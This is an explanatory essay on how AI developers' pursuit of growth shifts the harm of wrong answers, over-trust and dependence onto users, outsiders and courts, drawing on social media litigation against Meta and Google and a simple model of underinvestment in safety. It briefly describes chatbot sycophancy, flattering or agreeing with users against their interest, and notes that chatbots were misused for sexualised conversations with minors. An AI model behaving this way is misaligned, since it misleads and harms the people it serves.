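# How AI developers' pursuit of growth shifts risk onto users and regulators

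## What it means to shift a risk, and how AI developers earn money

A company shifts risk when it keeps the gains from a risky product while other people bear the losses. People accused factory owners, banks and drug makers of this long before AI. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, critics have also accused AI developers, the companies that train and supply AI models. The largest include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

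Critics argue that developers gain users and revenue quickly by releasing products before they are reliable, and that much of the harm from wrong answers and misplaced trust then falls on other people. Defenders reply that customers punish companies for bad products, so a careless company mostly hurts itself. They add that delay also harms people, who go without something useful while they wait.

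One small piece of evidence for the critics is the disclaimer OpenAI attaches to its chatbot: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that the disclaimer shifts the work of checking onto users, while the chatbot's confident tone gives its answers unearned credibility. They still hold users partly responsible, and accept that courts were right to penalise lawyers for citing false material from a chatbot. But a disclaimer alone proves little, since many ordinary products carry warnings. Its significance depends on whether people check answers after reading it, and whether those answers are still worth having after the time spent checking.

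Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) contains a more serious charge, that developers could do more to reduce false answers but put speed and scale first. Tim Sanders, an executive fellow at Harvard Business School and a vice president at the software marketplace G2, explained why: "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption." He offered no figures, so this is only an informed opinion. Despite this criticism, he told the same reporter that people should be using generative AI twice as much as they do.

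The defenders can cite what developers tell their investors. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and US law required it to list the risks beforehand. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports a warning that models could improve faster than the company can put safety measures in place, leading to safety incidents, government intervention and a damaged reputation. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes lists legal liability, tighter regulation, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. In each case, the developer could bear some of the loss from a failure. However, these are forecasts, and nobody in either piece estimates how large that share would be.

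### External costs and misjudged risks

Suppose a firm sells cheap fireworks with fuses that burn too fast, and a rocket sets fire to a neighbour's shed. The damage is an *external cost*, meaning a loss that a product causes but neither its maker nor its buyer pays for. The buyer also burns his hand. He knew that fireworks can burn people, but he thought these were about as safe as any others. He took a *misjudged risk*, meaning one that a user accepts but underestimates. His injury is not strictly an external cost, because the loss falls on him as the user. *Risk shifting* covers both cases, since the firm keeps the money from the sale either way.

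Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot how much notice she must give her tenant. The chatbot gives a period that is a month too short, in the same tone as a correct answer, and she acts on it. The tenant leaves in a hurry and spends a month in a hotel, which is an external cost. The landlord has to pay a lawyer, and she took that risk without knowing how large it was. If a court then orders her to repay the tenant, she pays the hotel bill instead of the tenant, and the developer still pays none of it.

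The two kinds of loss need different remedies. When users misjudge a risk, an accurate warning can help, because a user who knows the true odds can refuse the product or check its answers. But a warning to the landlord helps the tenant only if the landlord acts on it.

Misjudging the risk also affects the developer's incentives. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a chatbot that saves her $50 worth of time. She guesses that its mistakes will cost her $5 a month, so she expects to come out $25 ahead. If the mistakes actually cost her $40, she is $10 worse off every month, and the developer still has her $20. If she learned the true figure, she would cancel, and the developer would have a reason to improve the product. The formal argument that developers spend too little on safety extends this arithmetic to a whole market. If the mistakes do cost $5, she has made a good bargain and the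 developer has shifted nothing onto her. A lot of chatbot use is probably like that, because many mistakes, such as a bad dinner recipe, do little harm.

### Who bears the loss

The user agreed to the developer's terms, whether or not he read them. He counts as the buyer because he chose the product, even if the chatbot is free and he sees advertisements instead of paying. An outsider, such as the tenant, agreed to nothing and may not know that anyone used a chatbot. A public body has to respond whatever it thinks of the product, as when a court hears the dispute, a regulator investigates, or a hospital treats the patient.

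A single AI error can harm a lawyer, a client and a court. Damien Charlotin, a legal expert, keeps a database of decisions in cases where lawyers relied on material that AI had made up, and Axios counted more than 30 entries for May 2025. The lawyer may pay a penalty. The client, who had no say in how the lawyer did the research, may be left with a weaker case, and the judge spends time looking for precedents that do not exist. These lawyers are *deployers*, businesses or professionals who use a developer's model to serve their own customers or clients. Deployers are a complicated case because they sign the developer's terms and their clients usually do not.

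Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, keeps a register with Oxfam that has 103 entries on harms from AI and notes who bore each one. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) compares the register with Anthropic's share prospectus. Risk warnings fill about 30% of the prospectus, yet he found only one passing mention of over-reliance on AI and none of the loss of human skills. Harms to the public appear where they might become a cost to Anthropic. This description is fair, but it is weak evidence of neglect because a prospectus exists to tell investors about risks to them, as Chakravorti himself points out. Some of his examples also have little to do with chatbots, such as that of a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged.

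As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and with a stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Chakravorti proposes that the company publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to show how it does this.

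### Wrong answers, misplaced trust and dependence

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Language models answer by predicting one word after another from patterns in their training data. When those patterns do not determine the answer, the model usually produces a plausible guess.

*Over-trust* means relying on a model's answer more than its accuracy warrants. The landlord over-trusted the chatbot, but someone who asks it for a film and takes the first suggestion is probably not over-trusting it.

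*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user even when that means saying something false or acting against the user's interest. A chatbot that praises a hopeless business plan is sycophantic even if every fact in its reply is correct.

*Engagement* is how often and how long people use a product. Companies commonly measure it by the number of daily or weekly active users and the share of users who return. High engagement isn't harmful in itself, since people also return to products that help them.

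The harms at issue are wrong answers, misplaced trust and harmful dependence, which means relying on a chatbot for company or decisions so much that it harms the user. Dependence is the hardest of the three to address with a warning. Maitra and colleagues note that two companion chatbot services already carry warnings: Character.ai reminds users that the AI is not a real person, and Replika says that its AI is not equipped to give advice. They ask why apps that need such warnings are open to teenagers. Catastrophic risk, such as AI escaping human control, matters here only where a model of competition between developers depends on it.

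### Where the money comes from

Developers have three main sources of revenue. Consumers pay monthly subscriptions for better versions of a chatbot. Advertisers pay to appear beside the chatbot's answers or elsewhere in the company's products. Businesses pay for staff accounts, or build a model into their own software and pay according to how much text it processes.

OpenAI is not publicly listed, so most of its figures reach the public through executives, investors and reporters. Its revenue for July to September 2026 was $10bn, up nearly 50% on the previous quarter and almost three times the figure of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A person familiar with the matter attributed the growth to newer models and business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.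 But at the end of November, revenue was running at about $50bn a year, the same as two months before, and the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

Advertising is still a small part of that. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said ChatGPT's advertising was bringing in money at an annual rate of $2bn before the holiday season and $3bn just after the Cyber Monday sales (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). That is between 4% and 6% of the $50bn. Such a small share is a reason to doubt that a need to please advertisers explains OpenAI's conduct so far, though the share may grow, and with it advertising's influence on product choices.

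Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, earns more than OpenAI and relies heavily on business customers. Its amended filing shows revenue of $17bn in the third quarter, up from $11.6bn in the previous quarter and $1.4bn a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). About 11,900 customers pay it more than $100,000, and its prospectus never mentions advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). In the first nine months of 2026, its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, and nearly half of the total came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

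Google can pay for AI with money from an older business, search advertising. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported third-quarter revenue of $127.58bn and an operating profit of $40.58bn. About half of the revenue, $63.35bn, came from search and related advertising. Another $30.71bn came from cloud computing, where revenue had doubled in a year as businesses bought AI services (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Meta also relies on an older business, earning almost all its money from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other apps. A free assistant can earn money for Meta if it keeps people on the apps where the advertisements run.

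User numbers are harder to compare because companies count differently. Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, a gain of 350 million in a year, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) gave a figure of at least 700 million weekly users in February 2026 for all the leading AI systems combined. They judged that AI had spread faster than the personal computer.

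The defenders' argument depends partly on who pays, because customers' discipline is probably strongest in business sales and weakest in free consumer products. A company that spends millions of dollars a year on Claude can test it, negotiate and move to a competitor, and Anthropic would notice if one of its top five customers left. A person using a free app has little of that power and often cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Even a large customer polices only the errors that harm it, so it has no reason to complain if its own clients bear the loss and never trace the source.

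Strictness can also reduce revenue directly. Nolan reported that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage rules. On the first half's revenue of $16.3bn, that is roughly $0.8bn to $1.1bn.

### Why growth is urgent

A developer has to pay to train a model and reserve the computers to run it, no matter how few customers it has. Suppose these fixed costs are $12bn a year, and the developer charges each subscriber $240 a year and spends $120 of that on answering their questions. That leaves $120 per subscriber to cover the fixed costs, so the company needs 100 million subscribers to break even. If a rival then cuts its prices and the developer has to lower its own by a quarter, to $180, each subscriber contributes only $60 and the company needs twice as many subscribers, 200 million.

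Real companies face both falling prices and large spending commitments. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600m, and OpenAI has also cut its prices aggressively. Nolan found that Anthropic has committed to about $895bn of future spending, most of it for computing. At its third-quarter pace, the company would need about thirteen years of revenue to cover that.

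The company is in no danger of running out of cash. Its operating loss for the quarter was only $567m, partly because of an unusual charitable charge, and it had $146.6bn in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The pressure comes from the computing it has promised to buy. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) concludes that the business looks capable of reliable profit, but that the filing leaves open whether the company can grow fast enough to pay for that computing.

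Alphabet's commitments are larger still, at $1.08tn, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. But Alphabet takes in that much in a little over two years, so it could afford to hold a model back for months. OpenAI has much less room to do so. It is still far from profitable, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

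Investors add to the pressure, even on rich companies. Huamani (2026) reported in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* that Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading on the day it announced revenue growth of 25%. Revenue was about 0.3% below analysts' forecasts. Profit per share missed by far more, partly because of losses on investments, so worries about growth don't fully explain the fall. But one fund manager complained that search advertising was slowing when investors needed to see it speed up.

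Shareholders in the younger companies are paying mostly for growth. Anthropic's IPO price valued the company at $1.5tn, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That is about 22 times its annualized revenue, based on the latest quarter. OpenAI has been raising money at a valuation of $1.25tn, about 25 times its annualized revenue. These valuations make sense only if revenue multiplies. According to Axios, a company that raises money on promises that AI will replace search engines and workers has little wish to dwell on the technology's unreliability.

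Revenue also depends on releasing new models. Azhar calculates that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, which makes a delay of even two or three months look very expensive. The figure somewhat overstates the loss, because most customers who now pay for the new model would have kept paying for the old one. They would have less reason to stay, though, if a rival sold a better model.

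## How earlier internet platforms grew first and paid for harm later

Social networks and ride-hailing companies faced similar pressure to grow, and critics of AI developers often treat their history as a forecast. These services grew quickly because their size attracted more users, and under the law, other people bore much of the harm. That harm became clear only after millions had joined. Company staff gathered evidence of it, and courts made the companies pay years later.

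### Why size came first

A *platform* is a service that connects many users or businesses and grows more valuable as more of them join. Economists call this gain in value a *network effect*. A messaging app with 10 users allows 45 different pairs of people to talk, and one with 100 users allows 4,950. Most of those pairs will never want to talk, so the app's value grows more slowly than the number of pairs. But a newcomer will usually choose the app her friends use, even if a rival has better privacy settings.

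A company that delays its launch to make its platform safer can lose users to a faster rival. Suppose two similar photo apps are ready in the same month. One company spends another six months on protections for children, while the other signs up every pupil at a school. The careful company then has to persuade whole groups of friends to move at once, because nobody wants to move alone. By waiting, it has lost those pupils as well as six months of revenue.

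Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice-president, wrote in a June 2016 memo to staff, "The best products don't win. The ones everyone use win." He wrote that connecting people might cost a life by exposing someone to bullies, or help terrorists plan an attack, and that Facebook connected people anyway. After BuzzFeed News published the memo in 2018, Bosworth said he had not agreed with it even when he wrote it, and had wanted to start an argument. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he and most of the staff strongly disagreed with it. The memo is therefore poor evidence of company policy, but better evidence that a senior manager could foresee severe harm in 2016 and knew the case for growing regardless.

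Network effects also make customers less able to discipline a company by leaving. Zuckerberg told a jury in 2026 that keeping young users safe had always been a priority, and asked why people having a bad experience would "keep using the product", according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) offer one answer in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked university students how much they would need to be paid to leave an app for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Yet the students would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. A student may therefore stay on an app she wishes did not exist, because leaving alone means missing what her friends are doing.

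### How Section 230 removed most of the liability

Before 1996, an American online service could become liable for its users' posts by moderating them. One court found CompuServe, which did not review what users posted, not liable for a defamatory newsletter. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy as the publisher of a defamatory post, largely because Prodigy screened its message boards. Congressmen Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden thought this punished the wrong company. They wrote Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provides. It also protects a service that removes offensive posts in good faith.

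Courts soon read Section 230 broadly. In 1995 an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts that mocked the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the ads. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL, but more posts appeared. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that Section 230 barred his claim against AOL, even though he had told the company about the posts. AOL kept its subscribers' fees and did not have to compensate Zeran for the harm.

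The law allowed a platform to double its posts and advertising revenue without doubling its legal risk. It has exceptions, including for federal crimes and intellectual property, and in 2018 Congress added one for some sex-trafficking claims. Supporters of the law argue that forums and video sites could hardly exist if hosts had to check every post in advance, and that hosts facing lawsuits would delete anything controversial. They are probably right about much of this.

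Lawyers eventually found a way around platforms' legal immunity for what users post by suing over product design. Snapchat, a messaging app, had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. After three young men died in a high-speed crash in 2017, the parents of two of them argued that the filter encouraged dangerous driving. A federal appeals court let the case proceed in 2021 because the parents were suing over Snap's own product rather than anything a user had posted.

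### What the companies learned about harm

The harm a social network does is hard to measure at launch because it depends on how millions of people end up using it. The company can usually measure it first, since it holds the data and can survey its users.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to US regulators and The Wall Street Journal. In a 2019 slide, company researchers had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the affected girls thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. Body image was the exception. The girls' own opinions are also weak evidence that Instagram caused the harm. Still, Facebook had studied the question and had not published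 its findings. According to Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, the investigation that led to the states' lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's parent company, followed these reports.

New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes a May 2020 Meta presentation called "Teen Fundamentals", based partly on nearly 80 of the company's own product studies. Staff wrote that teenagers' love of novelty and reward left them "very vulnerable". They also diagrammed how fewer notifications led to fewer sessions, and so to less time spent on the platform. Witnesses described a 2018 internal report in which staff had already classed autoplay and endless scroll as "addictive-like". In August 2022, Meta's researchers estimated that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram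 in a given week showed signs of problematic use.

The clearest evidence that a company weighed revenue against penalties comes from Meta's handling of fraudulent advertisements. Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*, that Meta had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16bn, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged higher prices to those it suspected with less certainty. Staff estimated that the scam advertisements with the greatest legal risk brought in $3.5bn every six months, and they expected penalties of up to $1bn, which is less than two months of that revenue.

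Meta said the 10% estimate was rough and too broad because it included many legitimate advertisements. It also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Even half that share would be about $8bn a year in revenue. The people who lost money to the scams had misjudged the risk, and Meta kept the scammers' advertising payments.

### Uber and Airbnb

Uber and Airbnb relied much less on Section 230. They operated where the law was unclear or against them, and expected the law to change. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Such a company starts operating before officials have decided whether to allow it, and grows until a ban would anger many voters. It then asks its users to lobby for it.

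In 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the number of ride-hailing cars. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed customers the long waits it predicted under his plan and invited them to write to the city. The city dropped the proposal. San Francisco had banned most home rentals of under 30 days, but Airbnb hosts offered them anyway, and in 2014 the city legalized them with limits.

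Some of the people harmed early on had never used the service. On New Year's Eve 2013, an Uber driver waiting for his next fare hit and killed six-year-old Sofia Liu in San Francisco. Uber said the driver was not providing a service for the company at the time because he was not carrying or collecting a passenger. In 2014, California passed a law requiring insurance for drivers waiting between fares.

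But keeping Uber out of a city until every rule was ready would have deprived residents of a service they clearly wanted. In *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016) estimated that the rides Americans took in 2015 with UberX, Uber's cheaper service, were worth about $6.8bn more to them than they paid. One of the researchers worked for Uber, and the estimate leaves out losses to taxi drivers and other road users.

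Regulators did eventually impose some limits. New York capped the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018, and in 2023 it began enforcing registration rules that removed most of its short-term Airbnb listings. AI developers also have millions of users who might object to a ban. But Uber needed cities to change rules that stood in its way, whereas chatbots were legal in most countries from the day they appeared, so their developers often do well if legislators do nothing.

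### What Meta and Google had to pay in 2026

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the case of K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian also known as Kaley. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, and said compulsive use had damaged her mental health. Her lawyers argued that features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and beauty filters made the apps defective products. As in the Snapchat case, this argument meant they did not have to sue over users' posts.

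The jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn users of the risks, according to The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. It awarded $3m in compensation and $3m in punitive damages, and held Meta 70% responsible and Google 30%. Google's share is $1.8m and Meta's is $4.2m, which Meta earns in about 37 minutes. In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July, and Google said it would too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

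The verdict matters more as a guide to other cases. Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok face more than 3,000 injury claims from individuals and families and about 1,300 lawsuits from school districts, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). If 3,000 claims each ended with a $6m award, the companies would owe $18bn. The real total will probably be much lower, because some claims will fail and many will settle.

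New Mexico won two awards over child safety, which closely match the two kinds of loss in risk shifting. For one, the judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who had used Meta's platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would not have used them if properly informed. These users took a risk they had misjudged. The jury put their number at 75,000 and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375m.

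The other award, $567m in August, dealt largely with external costs. Meta's lawyers had argued that the company was like a polluting factory, which a court may order to stop its emissions and repair the damage but may not shut down. The judge accepted the comparison but used it against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as pollution that spread to families, schools, hospitals and the police.

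Meta often reports suspected child exploitation to the police without having an employee review the material first. A state investigator testified that officers therefore need a warrant to open about 75% of Meta's reports in New Mexico, a higher rate than for any other platform. He added that most of the reports were "junk tips". Meta saves money on reviewers, but police and judges have to spend time on the warrants.

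The largest agreement came on August 26, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, California. Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories, which had accused it of encouraging compulsive use by children and misleading the public about the risks. Meta must pay $12.19bn over ten years. The total rises to $17.1bn only if rival platforms accept similar safety terms and also make payments. Meta's headline figure of $18bn also includes a separate agreement with Texas. The federal judge soon approved the main deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

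The rivals are YouTube and TikTok. Meta (2026) argued that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. The argument is convenient for Meta, since the condition presses its competitors to accept the same costs, but it is plausible. The product changes depend on the rivals too. Teenagers now get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift. If the rivals join, the limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10pm to 7am.

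If Meta spreads the guaranteed money evenly over ten years, it pays about $1.22bn a year. Meta (2026) reported a net profit of $60.46bn for 2025, so each payment is about 2% of a year's profit, or roughly a week's earnings. Paying over time also makes the settlement cheaper, because at 5% interest, ten payments starting a year from now have a present value of about $9.4bn, compared with their total of $12.2bn.

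Comparing the penalty with Meta's total profit understates its size, however, because most of that profit comes from adults and from other countries. Raffoul, Ward and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Social media platforms generate billions of dollars in annual ad revenue from U.S. youth* that Instagram earned about $4.8bn from American users under 18 in 2022. The yearly payment is about a quarter of that. If the time limits work, they will reduce this revenue further. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company makes no money from people who "step away from the product" (Ortutay and Chan).

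In October, a New Mexico judge imposed a much larger penalty, ordering Meta to pay $25bn for deceiving Facebook users about privacy. The case arose from Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that harvested Facebook data to target advertisements in the 2016 election. The jury had found more than 43 million violations (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The judge reduced the penalty from $219bn, and the debt grows by 15% a year until Meta pays (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*).

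| Case | What Meta owes | Share of its 2025 profit | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M., March | $4.2m | Under 0.01% | Meta has appealed |
| New Mexico, child safety, March and August | $942m | 1.6% | Meta said it would appeal the jury's award |
| 47 states, August | $12.19bn over ten years | 2% a year | Settled |
| New Mexico, privacy, October | $25bn | 41% | Meta says it will win on appeal |

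If all four stand, Meta will owe about $38bn, or a little under eight months' profit. The penalties before October were arguably trivial for a company of this size, but that will change if the $25bn judgment survives. Investors seem to doubt that it will, or to care more about growth. Meta's shares rose 2% after the ruling. They rose as much as 7% after it announced its quarterly results later that day, although a $9.9bn charge for the states' settlement had helped push profit almost 50% below forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

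The delay before a penalty matters as much as its size. A company that can earn 8% a year on its money needs to set aside only about $46m today to pay a $100m penalty in ten years. By then, its managers may have collected their bonuses for growth and left.

### The dispute over cause

Meta denies the states' allegations, and the settlement contains no admission of wrongdoing. The payment is not good evidence of guilt either, because Meta had calculated that a defeat in Oakland could cost it as much as $1.4tn. Legal experts thought that figure unlikely or even impossible, but a company that saw even a 1% chance of such a loss would have reason to pay $14bn to avoid it.

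Meta's main defence is that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex" and cannot be linked to a single app. In the K.G.M. trial, the companies pointed to medical records indicating abuse at home, and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a factor. But the jury only had to decide whether the apps were a "substantial factor", which is much easier to establish than that they were the only cause.

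The New Mexico judge also heard statistical evidence from Zachary Ward, who co-wrote the Instagram revenue estimate. Ward analysed a 2023 survey of the state's pupils and concluded that 21% of the 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had one without social media. Three experts for Meta replied that studies had not definitively established that social media causes such problems. The judge thought the experts had set aside too much relevant evidence, and preferred Ward's analysis.

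The experts' objection still has some force. The judge also cited figures showing that pupils who used social media more than once an hour were 25% more likely to have attempted suicide than those who used it less. But unhappy teenagers may also turn to their phones more. Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in the survey, but no survey records all of them. His estimate also covers social media as a whole, not just Meta's platforms. A 2024 Pew survey found that 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. The judge accepted that other companies shared the blame and that Meta's platforms had benefits, such as helping isolated people find each other.

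So the verdicts held Meta responsible under particular legal tests, but they did not settle the scientific question. The case about scam advertisements doesn't depend on that question, because a person who sends money to a fraudster has a measurable loss.

### How well the comparison fits AI

The comparison best fits free chatbots supported by advertising, because their developers can also earn more when people stay longer. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on algorithms who testified in New Mexico, explained that a recommendation system gets better at whatever goal its owner sets. He said Meta set its system to maximise engagement but could have given more weight to safety or to what users value in the long run. Developers have a similar choice when they train a chatbot, because the answer that pleases a user today may not be the one that helps her most. The New Mexico judge also cited testimony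 that people could misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualised conversations with minors.

The comparison is weaker on liability because someone other than Meta writes most of what appears on Instagram, while a chatbot's answer is the developer's own output. That makes Section 230 a less obvious defence, although courts have not settled whether it covers AI output. Evidence may also be easier to find. Kaley's lawyers had to separate the effect of autoplay from the effect of the videos it played. The landlord who received the wrong notice period could print the conversation, though she would still have to prove that she relied on the answer. Developers may therefore face claims sooner than the platforms did, and some states have already sued OpenAI.

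Heavy use also costs AI developers more than it costs social media companies. An extra hour on Instagram costs Meta little and gives it more room for advertisements, while an extra hour with a chatbot uses expensive computing. If a developer charges each subscriber $240 a year and spends $120 on answering her questions, its margin disappears when she asks twice as many. Such a company would like her to keep paying but not to chat all day, much as a gym profits from members who rarely come. Advertising weakens that incentive to limit use. It brought in almost 98% of Meta's revenue in 2025, compared with roughly 6% of OpenAI's at its recent peak and apparently none of Anthropic's.

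Network effects are also weaker for chatbots than they were for earlier platforms. A chatbot can answer a tax question just as well if none of the user's friends has an account. Saved conversations and software built around a particular model make switching harder, but a dissatisfied user can leave without persuading anyone else to switch too. This supports the defenders' view that customers can punish a careless developer. But a cautious developer can also lose customers quickly to a rival with a better model, so the pressure to release early remains.

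Many paying AI customers want something different from what social media advertisers want. Meta's advertisers buy attention, and they lose nothing when a teenager stays up until 3am using its apps. A bank that pays for Claude to check contracts wants them checked correctly, at least when mistakes would hurt the bank itself.

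## Why a developer's own profit buys too little safety

A bank that pays an AI developer to check contracts correctly gives the developer a reason to prevent mistakes. But a developer that considers only its own profit will spend no more on prevention than it expects to get back, and much of the benefit goes to other people. A simple formula gives the resulting shortfall in prevention and the part of it that customers could remove.

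### A formula for safety spending

Suppose a developer spends an amount *s* on safety in a year, and its product then causes harm of A/s, where A is a fixed number that measures how dangerous the product is. Doubling the spending halves the harm, so the first few dollars do the most good, as when a company fixes its most obvious faults first. The developer bears a share of the harm, written λ (the Greek letter lambda), through lost customers, lower prices, compensation or fines. If λ is 1 it bears all the harm, and if λ is 0 it bears none. Its total cost is

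s + λA/s.

An extra dollar of spending reduces the harm by about A/s², and the developer saves λ times that. Its cost is lowest when the last dollar it spends saves it exactly one dollar, which happens at

s = √(λA).

In an invented example with A = 10,000 and amounts in millions of dollars, a developer that bears all the harm spends $100m on safety, and $100m of harm remains. A developer that bears 4% of the harm spends $20m, and $500m of harm remains.

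The developer that spends $20m has no financial reason to spend more. Another $1m would reduce the harm by about $24m, but the developer's share of that saving would be only about $950,000. By spending $20m instead of $100m, it saves $64m but imposes an extra $384m of harm on other people.

Some harm remains even when λ is 1, because preventing more would cost more than it saved. "Too little safety" therefore means less than the amount that minimizes the sum of safety spending and harm. In this example the minimum is $200m, but with a developer that has a 4% share, the total is $520m.

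Spending rises with the square root of λ, which supports the defenders of the market. If λ rises from 4% to 25%, spending rises to $50m, harm falls to $200m, and their total falls to $250m. This removes most of the waste, although the developer still bears only a quarter of the harm. But the result depends on the first dollars spent preventing a lot of harm, which is doubtful for any harm that takes years of research to prevent.

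### What delay costs, and whom

Safety work also takes time. Suppose each dollar spent on safety delays a release enough that the developer loses *g* dollars of revenue, net of the cost of serving customers. Each safety dollar then costs the developer 1 + *g* dollars, so its safety spending falls to √(λA/(1 + *g*)).

| Share of harm the developer bears (λ) | Revenue lost per safety dollar (g) | Safety spending | Harm |
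|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $100m | $100m |
| 1 | 3 | $50m | $200m |
| 0.04 | 0 | $20m | $500m |
| 0.04 | 3 | $10m | $1,000m |

How much society loses when a developer loses revenue depends on what the customer does instead. If an impatient customer pays a rival $20, the developer's loss is largely a transfer to the rival, and the customer still has a chatbot, though it may suit her less well. If she goes without a chatbot, the hours it would have saved her are a loss to society, because nobody else gains them.

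Suppose that of every $3 lost to delay, $2.50 goes to rivals and 50 cents is benefit that users go without. Each dollar spent on safety then costs society $1.50, and the best amount to spend is √(10,000/1.5), or about $82m. Delay therefore justifies spending somewhat less than $100m, but nowhere near as little as the $10m that the developer with a 4% share would spend.

Users can lose more in benefits than the developer loses in revenue, because people often value a product at more than its price, as Uber's passengers did. But for $10m to be the right amount in this example, users would have to lose $99 of benefits for every dollar spent on safety. That could happen if the product saved lives and the safety work was cheap but slow. It is hard to believe of most new chatbot versions, because users can keep using the old one in the meantime.

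Economists also disagree about delay because they assume different things about how people discover harms. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), society learns about the risks over time, and the best path is gradual adoption that usually speeds up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies that do not bear all the damage will not follow the best path on their own.

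*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that this kind of conclusion depends heavily on how regulators learn. If they learn about harms mainly from real use, waiting teaches them little, and faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms. This is a serious argument for early release, but it works only if somebody records the harms and tells the regulator. Facebook, for example, learned a good deal about Instagram from real use and did not publish it.

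The formula treats g as fixed, but the revenue a developer loses by waiting depends on how fast its rivals release, which race models describe.

### Buyers who cannot see quality

Suppose a chatbot's mistakes cause $100 of losses, $60 to users and $40 to outsiders. If users could foresee their losses and compare products, they would pay $60 less for this chatbot than for a perfect one. If outsiders could always win compensation from the developer, it would pay them the other $40. Then λ would be 1, and the developer would maximize its profit by choosing the right amount of safety. Each of these conditions often fails.

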